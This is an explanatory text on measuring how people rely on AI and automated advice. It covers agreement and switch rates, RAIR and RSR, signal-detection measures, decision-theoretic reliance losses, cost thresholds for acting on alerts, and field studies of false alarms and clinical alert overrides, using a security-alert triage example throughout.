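An evaluator who knows only how often people agree with advice and switch to it can miss differences in how well they use it, as an experiment in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) shows. In the experiment, 249 people answered logic questions with advice that was right on four of every six, then estimated how many of the six they had answered correctly. People who underestimated their score and people who estimated it exactly agreed with the advice about equally often (70% and 69%) and switched to it in a similar share of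 disagreements (50% and 53%). Yet those who underestimated their score got 72% of the questions right, compared with 61% for those who estimated it exactly. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 67% of the time, compared with 41%. The grouping itself explains part of the gap in accuracy, since people who answer more questions correctly are more likely to underestimate their score.

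### Accepting right and wrong verdicts

Splitting the agreement fraction by whether the verdict was right brings in the truth:

- acceptance of right verdicts = 120 / 140 = 0.86
- acceptance of wrong verdicts = 48 / 60 = 0.80

Overreliance is then 80%, and underreliance, the rejection of right verdicts, is 20 / 140 or 14%. Each figure is misleading without the other, because operators can have zero underreliance by accepting every verdict or zero overreliance by rejecting every verdict. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts matters most, and here it is only six percentage points.

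An evaluator can calculate these rates from a concurrent test because they don't require an answer from the operator before the model's output appears. But they count decisions the model changed together with decisions that would have been the same without it. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a model that leads a competent person into an error and a model that fails to correct someone who would have erred anyway.

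Papers also use "overreliance" for different fractions. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis defines it as the number of times people changed a right first answer to a wrong one, divided by all initial disagreements. In the example that is 24 / 86, or 28%. Dividing the same 24 by the 36 cases in which such a change was possible gives 67%. For underreliance the three methods give 23%, 40% and 14%. A reader who sees 28% overreliance reported for one product and 80% for another should check the denominators before comparing the products.

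### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues built their two measures so that each has a denominator of its own:

- RAIR = switches to a right verdict / cases with a wrong first answer and a right verdict = 30 / 50 = 0.60
- RSR = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and a wrong verdict = 12 / 36 = 0.33

The operators in the example accepted the model's verdict in 60% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own verdict in 33% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. Schemmer and colleagues plot the two values as a point on a chart, where the theoretical ideal is 1 (100%) for both. They expect no one to reach it, partly because some of a model's errors are random and have no pattern a person could recognise.

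RSR and RAIR need to be read together, as the paper's own experiment shows. In it, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was right half the time. In the group that saw advice without explanations, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. Participants therefore switched to wrong advice in 28% of cases and to right advice in 30%, so they hardly distinguished between the two. The paper takes the high RSR as a sign that participants could tell when the advice was wrong, but they were reluctant to change their minds, which produces a high RSR whether or not people notice anything wrong.

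A useful check is therefore to compare RAIR with 1 − RSR, the rate of switching to wrong verdicts. In the worked example these are 60% and 67%, so the operators switched to the model's verdict slightly more often when it was wrong. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 10 percentage points even if all the cases are independent. The two rates give no sign that the operators chose well when to switch.

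Some studies combine the pair into a single measure called accuracy with initial disagreement, which is the share of disagreements that end in a correct final answer. Here it is 42 / 86, or 49%. The operators would have scored 58% on the same cases by always deferring to the model and 42% by never deferring. Unlike RAIR and RSR, the combined measure depends on how many of the disagreements the model was right about, so it isn't comparable between tests with different error rates.

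RAIR and RSR also leave out all 114 of the 200 decisions in which the model confirmed the operator's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because nobody can tell from three identical answers whether the operator relied on the model or on their own judgment. This is reasonable for studying persuasion, but less so for judging the safety of a monitoring room. The excluded decisions include half of the 48 wrong verdicts that the operators accepted. An operator who was about to search the logs again might have stopped because the model agreed, and this would not affect RSR.

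The pair can also change even if operators respond to advice the same way as before. After training, operators might get the easy alerts right on their own, leaving only hard ones among their wrong first answers. RAIR is then calculated on a harder set of cases than before the training. An evaluator comparing two periods should report unaided accuracy alongside the pair.

### Answers on a scale and partly accepted advice

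Some systems ask for an estimate instead of a choice, for example the probability that an alert is an attack. Weight of advice measures how far the operator moves towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An operator who starts at 20%, sees the model's 80% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down and with absolute values, so copying the formula from there is unsafe. Dropping the sign is risky in any case, because an operator who moves further away from the advice would appear to have moved towards it.

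The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. It also ignores whether the advice was right. A more practical problem for monitoring is that it may not track the decision. If operators escalate anything above 50% and the model's estimate is 80%, an operator who moves from 20% to 45% has a weight of 0.42 but still closes the alert, while one who moves from 45% to 55% has a weight of only 0.29 but escalates it. When there are only two possible answers, each disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, so the average is the switch fraction.

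In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that agreement, switching and similar measures suit models that output a single label but work poorly for language models. A language model may argue for both options or support a recommendation with several points, and a person may accept the argument but not the recommendation. Conversations also have no single moment when the advice arrives. For open-ended output, they suggest measuring how much of the model's text a person adopts, for instance by counting the words or suggestions taken from it or comparing the final version with the person's own draft to see how much it changed.

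This objection matters less for alert triage, because closing or escalating an alert is still a single decision with a true answer. It does apply to the rest of the operator's work on the alert. Suppose the model writes "benign, caused by a faulty browser", and the operator escalates the alert but copies the faulty browser into the incident report as an established fact. The formulas would record an override, even though the operator relied on the model for the cause, which the next analyst will read. An evaluator can cover such cases by scoring the decision, the stated cause and the evidence separately.

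### Discrimination and the acceptance criterion

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how readily an operator accepts verdicts and how well the operator tells right verdicts from wrong ones. In the theory, the operator has some amount of evidence for each verdict and accepts the verdict when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Right verdicts tend to come with more evidence than wrong ones, but the two distributions of evidence overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in units of their spread. The acceptance criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them.

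Let H be the acceptance rate for right verdicts and F the rate for wrong ones. With the formulas that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives for two distributions of equal spread,

- d′ = z(H) − z(F) = z(0.857) − z(0.80) = 1.07 − 0.84 = 0.23
- c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)) = −½ (1.07 + 0.84) = −0.95

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the operator does not discriminate between right and wrong verdicts. With a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold, an operator would accept 69% of right verdicts and 31% of wrong ones. A negative c means the operator tends to accept verdicts, whether right or wrong. The operators in the example have this tendency and are also poor at discriminating between right and wrong verdicts.

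The operators' first answers separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than their final answers did. The first answers matched 64% of the right verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones, giving a d′ of 0.62 and a criterion c of −0.06. After the operators saw the verdicts, discrimination fell by more than half and the criterion dropped sharply. Accuracy still rose by three points, because they deferred more often to a model that is right more often than they are. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that they used the model well.

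*Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates the same quantities from initial disagreements alone. H is then RAIR and F is 1 − RSR, so d′ = z(RAIR) + z(RSR). In the example, this gives 0.25 − 0.43 = −0.18, compared with 0.23 for all decisions. The value for all decisions reflects everything that links the final answers to the truth, including what the operators knew at the start, while the value for disagreements reflects only their choice of when to accept the model's answer. A reported d′ is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which decisions it covers.

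When there are no first answers, *Beyond AI advice* infers the same two rates from a control group that works without the model. The arithmetic is the same as in Tejeda and colleagues' formulas for concurrent tests. In the example, the inferred rates are 0.60 on right verdicts and 0.67 on wrong ones. These match the rates from the sequential data, as they should when both groups start with the same ability.

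The table compares several switching rules, using the same 200 verdicts and first answers. In the second row, the operators switch as often as they did in the example, but more of their switches are to correct verdicts.

| Switching | Agreement | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | d′, all decisions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as in the example | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
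| same number, better chosen | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| always | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | no value | 0.70 |
| never | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Operators who never switch have a perfect RSR and a higher d′ than those in the example, yet they are right least often. A high d′ therefore does not prove that operators are using the model, because they may be ignoring it and relying on their own knowledge.

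The table shows "no value" where an acceptance rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. With 20 alerts per operator, this will happen often. A common correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to score how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. In a reliance test, the correction can make operators appear to discriminate when they don't. An operator who accepts all 14 right verdicts and all 6 wrong ones gets corrected rates of 14.5 / 15 and 6.5 / 7, and so a d′ of 0.37, which is higher than the d′ for the whole example.

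Fitting one model to all the operators is safer than averaging their individual scores:

z(probability of accepting) = −c + d′ × x + operator + alert

Here x is +½ for a right verdict and −½ for a wrong one, and the last two terms serve the same purpose as in the mixed-effects model for RSR.

Published values of d′ may also refer to detecting the event instead of judging the model's verdict. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the signal is the event the system monitors for, such as a real attack, and d′ describes how well a person or system detects it. An operator who copies every verdict of an excellent model has a high d′ by this definition, but shows no ability to tell the model's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

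A lenient criterion can be the right one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) calculates that people should report a signal more readily after a system raises an alert, because the alert makes a signal more probable. The same logic applies to accepting verdicts. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is the one that maximises accuracy, which is ln(share of verdicts wrong / share right) / d′. For a model that is right 70% of the time and operators with a d′ of 0.23, this is below −3.5, which means accepting almost every verdict. By this standard, the operators in the example were too strict, even though they accepted 80% of the wrong verdicts. Where a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, the best criterion will differ between "benign" and "malicious" verdicts.

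### How much of the loss comes from relying too much

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, addresses a contradiction that also appears in the example. When a person working with a model does better than the person alone but worse than the model alone, the person seems to have relied on the model too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the individual mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like too much reliance. The framework resolves this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same choices.

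The ideal decision-maker sees the operator's first answer, the model's verdict and the evidence, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. With one point for each right decision, the calculation for the example is as follows.

- The reliance level is the probability of choosing the model's answer when it differs from the operator's. It is 54 / 86 = 0.63, the same as the switch fraction.
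- The rational baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always using the operator's answer (0.63) or always using the model's (0.70). It is 0.70.
- The rational benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the evidence separated all the cases perfectly, they would be right whenever either answer was right, which is 126 + 50 = 176 times, or 0.88.
- The most that a combination of operator and model can add to the baseline is 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18. Guo and colleagues express losses as fractions of this amount.

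The ideal decision-maker would choose the model in 50 of the 86 disagreements, a reliance level of 0.58. The operators' level is 0.63, so they overrely. To find out how much this costs, Guo and colleagues imagine someone with perfect judgment who must nevertheless choose the model as often as the operators did. This person would take all 50 right verdicts and then have to accept four wrong ones, for a score of 172 / 200 = 0.86. The gap between the benchmark and the operators' 0.66 then divides into two parts:

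- reliance loss = (0.88 − 0.86) / 0.18 = 0.11
- discrimination loss = (0.86 − 0.66) / 0.18 = 1.11

Operators lost 4 decisions by following the model too often and 40 by following it on the wrong alerts. The normalized losses add up to more than 1 because the operators scored below the baseline.

Telling these operators to trust the model less would therefore help very little. If they cut their switches from 54 to 50 but chose them no better, they would lose about 2.2 good switches and avoid about 1.8 bad ones, so their right decisions would drop from 132 to about 131.6. They need a way to recognise which of the model's verdicts are wrong.

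Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with a model's help. People accepted advice more often than was ideal, but this hardly reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. Bansal's team had instead suggested that explanations failed to improve results because people overrelied.

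Their reanalysis of a hotel-review study by Lai and Tan found that the model was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from also having a person's answer. Such a test can't show whether operators add anything. Calculating the baseline and benchmark from pilot data would reveal this problem before the full test.

Pooling operators' decisions can hide reliance loss. Suppose two operators each disagree with the model on ten alerts, and the model is right on five of each ten. If one operator always defers to the model and the other never does, their combined reliance level is 50%, which is the ideal, even though one overrelies and the other underrelies. Guo and colleagues therefore match the reliance level of each participant separately. The 0.11 in the ten-operator example is calculated as if all ten behaved alike, and it would probably be higher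 with real data.

The framework doesn't explain what causes poor discrimination. An operator may misjudge either the model's chance of being right or their own, and the remedies differ. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a change that reduces one loss will probably affect the other.

### Why the perfect-information benchmark is only an upper bound

The benchmark of 0.88 assumes that the evidence shows, for every alert, whether the operator or the model is right. In a real test, nearly every alert is unique. If the evaluator calculates the best choice for each alert from its known outcome, the ideal decision-maker never errs, because the evaluator has in effect given them the answers. Guo and colleagues call this overfitting and treat the result as an upper bound.

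For a lower bound, they group similar cases and tell the ideal decision-maker only which group a case belongs to. More groups allow better decisions but bring back the overfitting, so they choose the number of groups by testing the result on held-out data.

Suppose the only useful clue in the worked example is whether the model's log search returned any records. The search returned records in 50 of the 86 disagreements, and the model was right in 38 of these. It was right in only 12 of the other 36. The best policy is to follow the model when the search found something and the operator otherwise. That gives 90 + 38 + 24 = 152 right decisions, a benchmark of 0.76 instead of 0.88. The loss from poor discrimination falls from 40 decisions to about 19. As a fraction of the possible gain over the baseline, however, it rises from 1.11 to 1.56, because that gain has fallen from 0.18 to 0.06. Fractional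 losses are therefore not comparable between tests with different benchmarks, and an evaluator should also report the number of decisions lost.

If no clue separates the cases where the model is right from those where it is wrong, operators do best by following it in every disagreement, since it is right in 50 of 86. The ideal reliance level is then 100%, and the operators' 63% counts as underreliance. With perfect clues, the ideal was 58%, so the same 63% counted as overreliance. Determining whether the operators overrelied or underrelied therefore requires knowing what they could have learned from the evidence available to them.

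### When accepting a wrong verdict is reasonable

Every measure that separates right verdicts from wrong ones uses information the operator didn't have. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and consider the definition problematic because it depends on how things happened to turn out. For example, two alerts may have identical log entries and identical "benign" verdicts even though one is an attack. If an operator closes both, one decision counts as appropriate reliance and the other as overreliance, although the operator had the same grounds for each.

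Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which deferring to the model is appropriate when the model is expected to perform better than the person. Guo and colleagues add that a label of "appropriate" or "inappropriate" doesn't show the size of the mistake. Even if both verdicts turn out wrong, accepting one when the model is 51% likely to be right and the operator 49% is a much smaller fault than accepting one when those chances are 10% and 90%.

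But expected performance depends on how narrowly one defines the kind of case. Suppose a model is right on 95% of alerts and an operator on 80%. Under a strategy-based standard that treats all alerts as one kind of case, the operator would be right to accept every verdict unread, even a wrong verdict on an alert whose log plainly shows an attack. A fair standard has to account for what the operator could have found out in the time available.

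Outcome grading is also easier to defend for rates than for single decisions. Luck affects individual alerts, but over hundreds of them an operator who can recognise errors will accept wrong verdicts at a lower rate than right ones. If the two rates are equal, the operator isn't discriminating, but the rates can't show whether the operator missed signs of error or the evidence contained none.

Experts can help separate these explanations by reviewing the same evidence without knowing the true answer. Suppose they judge that the evidence favoured the wrong verdict in 12 of the 36 cases in which the operators were first right and the model wrong. If the operators kept their answer in 2 of those 12 cases and in 10 of the other 24, their RSR is 33% overall (12 / 36) but 42% where the evidence exposed the error (10 / 24). The 14 switches in those 24 cases are the ones to investigate first.

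The opposite mistake is to treat reliance as appropriate just because the verdict was right. An operator who accepts a correct verdict without opening the log scores as well as one who checked it. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording whether people open the sources, since heavy reliance with little checking may indicate overreliance even when the usual measures look good.

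## When an override is right: rare events, false alarms and the cost of a miss

RAIR, RSR and final accuracy weight every mistake equally. In monitoring, though, a missed attack usually does far more harm than spending a few minutes checking a harmless alert. An operator can therefore be right to check an alert that is probably harmless, or a "benign" verdict that is probably correct.

### The threshold for acting on an alert

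An operator who thinks an alert is real with probability p can act on it or leave it. Let C_F be the cost of acting when nothing is wrong. Let C_M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to leave a real event than to act on it. Then

- expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_F
- expected cost of leaving it = p × C_M

Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_M is larger than (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to

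p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss and a needless check are equally bad, the operator should act when the event is more likely real than not. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the operator should act when the probability that the event is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Only the ratio matters, so managers can agree on how many needless checks they would accept to avoid one miss, without putting a price on an attack.

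Each action has its own threshold for how likely an attack must be. If disconnecting a healthy server does as much harm as 20 needless checks, because people lose the use of it, the threshold for disconnecting is 20/70, or 29%. An operator who puts the chance of an attack at 10% should read the logs but leave the server running. That operator disbelieves the "malicious" verdict but still responds to it by reading the logs, so an evaluator has to decide beforehand which action counts as following the verdict.

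The same rule applies to "benign" verdicts. With a threshold of 2%, an operator should check any "benign" verdict that has less than a 98% chance of being right. Suppose an operator escalates an alert because they are only 95% sure it is harmless, and it proves harmless. The usual formulas count this as underreliance, even though the decision was sound.

The rule assumes that acting prevents the loss and that the operator has time to act. On a busy night, time spent checking one alert delays the next, so the threshold for checking rises. The operator also has to estimate p, usually from experience, unless the alarm displays it.

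### A thousand cases, ten of them real

Suppose a model screens 1,000 cases, of which 10 are real events. It flags 90% of the real events and 10% of the harmless cases, which makes 9 + 99 = 108 flags. Only 9 of these (8.3%) are real, so an operator who assumes that each flag is a false alarm will be right 11 times out of 12.

Operators should still check an alarm that has only an 8.3% chance of being real if a miss is 50 times as harmful as a needless check. At that ratio, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 2%. The table compares three policies at the same ratio.

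| Policy | Needless checks | Misses | Right decisions | Cost, in needless checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check nothing | 0 | 10 | 99% | 500 |
| check the flagged cases | 99 | 1 | 90% | 149 |
| check everything | 990 | 0 | 1% | 990 |

Operators who check nothing make the most correct decisions, but this approach costs more than three times as much as checking the flags. Scoring operators on accuracy would therefore reward those who ignore the model.

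Checking the flagged cases prevents 9 misses and adds 99 needless checks, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a needless check. Only one of the 892 unflagged cases is real, so checking those too would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 891 times as bad. Managers who disagree about whether the ratio is 20 or 500 should still agree that operators ought to check the flagged cases and leave the rest.

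Whether an operator should follow a flag depends heavily on the base rate. The odds that a flag is real equal the odds before the flag multiplied by 0.9/0.1, or 9. In the example, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 11. If only one case in 10,000 were real, a flag from the same model would be real about 0.09% of the time, and at a cost ratio of 50 the operator would be right to ignore it. At that ratio, following a flag and ignoring it break even when about one case in 450 is real. A vendor's detection and false-alarm rates are therefore not enough to show whether operators should follow the flags, which is why Parasuraman and Riley criticised designers for ignoring the base rate.

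Users often ignore how rare an event is, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a breast-cancer screen that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet physicians often put the chance at 80%.

To justify closing a flag, an operator needs evidence that distinguishes it from the others, even if they correctly believe that most flags are false. Suppose the suspicious traffic comes from the organisation's own security scanner, and that this source is 20 times as common among harmless flags as among real ones. The odds that the flag is real then drop from 1:11 to 1:220, a probability of 0.45%, and the operator is right to close it.

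The arithmetic can also show that a model's verdict is uninformative. In the benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues, about 18% of the alerts that the model dismissed after an empty log search were real attacks. Attacks also made up about 18% of all alerts in the benchmark, so these dismissals gave an operator almost no information. At a cost ratio of 50, every one of them was worth checking. In a live queue where 1% of alerts are real, an equally uninformative dismissal would leave about a 1% chance of an attack. The operator could close that alert because attacks are rare, with or without the model's verdict.

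A reviewer can use the threshold to judge overrides after the event. Once the organisation has set the cost ratio, the reviewer estimates how likely the event was to be real, based on what the operator could have found out in the time available. Overriding a "malicious" verdict is justified if that probability is below the threshold, and overriding a "benign" verdict is justified if it is above. The reviewer can also use these costs, instead of one point per right decision, to calculate Guo and colleagues' measures of reliance loss and discrimination loss.

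### Responding to an alarm and trusting its silence

Operators need to decide separately how to respond to a flag and to the absence of one. In the 1,000-case example, the operator should respond to a flag because 8.3% of flagged cases are real events, and should stay passive without one because only 0.1% of unflagged cases are. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) calls acting when the alarm sounds *compliance* and staying passive while it is silent *reliance*, a narrower sense of the word than the usual one. With a triage model, an operator complies by escalating after a "malicious" verdict and relies, in this narrow sense, by closing the alert after a "benign" verdict.

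If operators followed the threshold rule, extra false alarms would make them slower to respond to alarms, and extra misses would make them check more during silence. Neither kind of error would affect the other response. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. After practice, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. One group worked without an alarm. Of the other three, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm prone to false alarms, and one had an alarm prone to misses. The researchers told each group what kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right.

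| Alarm | Right when it sounded | Right when silent | Response time when an alarm was correct | d′ for detecting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Misses affected only reliance in the narrow sense, which is trusting the alarm when it is silent. Students whose alarm missed failures responded to its alerts as fast as students with a perfect alarm. They watched the gauge closely and accepted the alarm's silence in only 5% of the cases where it missed a failure. But this vigilance also led them to report failures more often when the alarm was correctly silent.

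False alarms changed how students behaved both when the alarm sounded and when it was silent. Students who got false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students with a perfect one, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also detected failures less well than students with no alarm. Their joystick tracking was worse even on trials when the alarm never sounded, although this alarm never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauge until it went off. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect alarm or none.

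An earlier eye-tracking experiment had a similar result. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, participants flew a simulated drone with an imperfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew participants' gaze towards the instruments the alarm monitored and away from their other tasks.

One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An operator who keeps seeing false alarms may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The sounds themselves may also have been distracting, and Dixon and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. Each group had only eight students, and the alarm prone to false alarms went off on 32 of the 40 harmless trials. Dixon and colleagues caution that the lopsided result doesn't rule out a single underlying kind of trust.

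The experiment suggests that too many wrong "malicious" verdicts from a triage model could lead operators to doubt its "benign" ones as well. But a "benign" verdict comes with a paragraph of reasons, which operators don't get when an alarm stays silent, and they may examine the verdict more or less closely because of it. An evaluator should report acceptance of the two verdicts separately, because a combined figure could hide a fall in one and a rise in the other.

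### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect occurs when operators ignore real alerts, or respond late, because so many earlier ones were false. The slow responses in Dixon's experiment are one example. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) mentions aircraft collisions that people have partly blamed on the effect, and reports that false alarms cause it in health care and systems monitoring.

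A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may come too close. The 2009 conference paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, the researchers recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost their required separation. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert went off.

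Five facilities are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and they may differ in traffic, staffing and other ways. Still, the contrast with the laboratory result makes sense. Controllers watch the aircraft as their main task, so they have usually seen the problem before the alert goes off, whereas the students had to leave another task to read the gauge. Security analysts are closer to the students in this respect because they often first learn of an event from the alert, so the reassuring result from air traffic control may not apply to them.

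Other field studies have found even higher rates of unhelpful alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in US centres that handle aircraft between airports. Their estimate rests partly on how often controllers responded, so an ignored alert looks like a nuisance, and the estimate can't show whether controllers ignored alerts that mattered.

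Expert review avoids that circularity. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), specialists reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of operation in West African upper airspace and classified 313 as false. Misaligned position data from different sensors was one of the causes. With 2 real alerts in 315, a glance at the radar is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 157 times as much harm as a needless look. Missing a possible mid-air collision certainly does, so even with this many false alarms, repairing the sensor data is a better remedy than having controllers stop looking.

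To test for a cry-wolf effect, an evaluator needs response rates and times for real alerts alone. Suppose operators respond to 90% of real alerts and 20% of false ones. If half the alerts are false, they respond to 55% of all alerts. If the false share rises to 90%, they respond to only 27%, even though they treat each kind of alert as before.

### Complacency under steady automation

Operators may stop checking automation that seems to work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a study of this with 40 people in a flight simulator. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and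 alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant automation had low reliability, so the constancy itself seems to have contributed to complacency, not just high reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or not.

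A 15-minute test in which operators only judge alerts would probably miss complacency. The test needs to last well beyond 20 minutes and give operators other work, such as writing reports or answering calls. The 20-minute figure comes from a 1993 cockpit simulation, so complacency may set in at a different point with a language model. An evaluator can look for that point by plotting the share of wrong verdicts that operators catch over the session and seeing when it drops.

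Checking less can be correct. In the 1,000-case example, an operator who never looks at an unflagged case is following the threshold rule. Complacency is a fault when an operator doesn't look even though the chance of a miss is above the threshold. An evaluator has to know how often "benign" verdicts are wrong before blaming operators for accepting them without checking.

### When the model distorts the base rate

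A model can also give operators a false idea of what is common. If some outcomes appear too rarely in its training data (class imbalance), it predicts the others too often. Von Felten and colleagues trained one model on equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue fever, and another mostly on dengue. The skewed model scored 95% on its own training data. A buyer who saw only that figure would have picked the worse model, because on a balanced test set the skewed model scored 73% and the balanced model 82%.

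The participants, who had little medical expertise, judged 60 patients with each model. The researchers told them that colds were the most common disease and that dengue was very rare in Europe. The researchers chose the patients so that each model was right on exactly 30 of the 60. Because the models made the same number of errors, differences in reliance came from the pattern of those errors.

When participants were wrong and the balanced model was right, they switched to its answer in 55% of cases on average (a RAIR of 0.55). When they were right and it was wrong, they kept their own answer in 58% (an RSR of 0.58). With the skewed model, average RAIR fell to 0.12 and RSR rose to 0.75. The higher RSR isn't evidence of better judgment, because participants switched from a right answer to the skewed model's wrong one in 25% of cases, but from a wrong answer to its right one in only 12%. Participants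 using the balanced model switched more often when its answer was right (55%) than when it was wrong (42%), so they showed at least some ability to tell good advice from bad.

The researchers suggest that RAIR was low for the skewed model because people noticed its bias and stopped following its advice. But the model still influenced them. Advice from the balanced model cut the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed model raised them by more than half. As the trials went on, participants using the skewed model also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw its advice, while those using the balanced model became less likely to.

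A flaw in the test complicates this result. Dengue was far more common among the test patients than in the Europe that participants had read about, so someone who often chose dengue was neglecting the stated base rate but could still have been right about the patient. The researchers also acknowledge that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion seen, could explain part of the pattern. For a monitoring room, the drift in first answers is probably the most important finding. An operator who spends months with a model that labels too much traffic as malicious may come to see attacks where a newcomer would not. An evaluator can look for this by periodically giving operators a few alerts without the model and comparing their answers over time.

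### Overrides of clinical alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides for longer than most other users of alerts. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the ordering software may warn of an allergy, an unsafe dose or a clash with another drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with data from 2000 to 2017. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts. Reviewers who examined the patients' records judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate, depending on the study. These systems mostly applied fixed rules and did not provide the kind of explanations a language model produces, so the rates are weak evidence about newer products.

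Three studies show that the override rate tracks the number of bad decisions poorly. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged unjustified.

| Study | Alerts and period | Overridden | Overrides judged justified | Unjustified overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* | kidney-related drug warnings, 2009–2011 | 78% | 29% | 55 |
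| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | drug interactions in primary care, 2009–2011 | 60% | 68% | 19 |
| Park and colleagues | emergency-department drug warnings, 2019–2020 | 93% | 96% | 4 |

The row with the highest override rate also has the fewest unjustified overrides. The figures in the last column are rough because the reviewed samples were not typical of all alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, for example, drew its 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. The overrides that its reviewers rejected included some for drug combinations that put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

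An individual's override rate is also a poor guide to whether their overrides are appropriate. In the kidney study, the 25 most frequent overriders rejected 95% of their alerts and everyone else rejected 79%, yet reviewers judged the two groups' overrides almost equally appropriate. Disciplining only those 25 would have left most of the inappropriate overrides unaddressed.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, also judged the alerts, which makes their study the most informative of the three. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from a hospital in Seoul and found only 28 (7.3%) relevant to the patient, close to the 8.3% in the 1,000-case example. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and the panel considered 340 of those overrides justified. The other 15 overrides were of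 relevant alerts, so doctors overrode more than half of the 28 relevant alerts.

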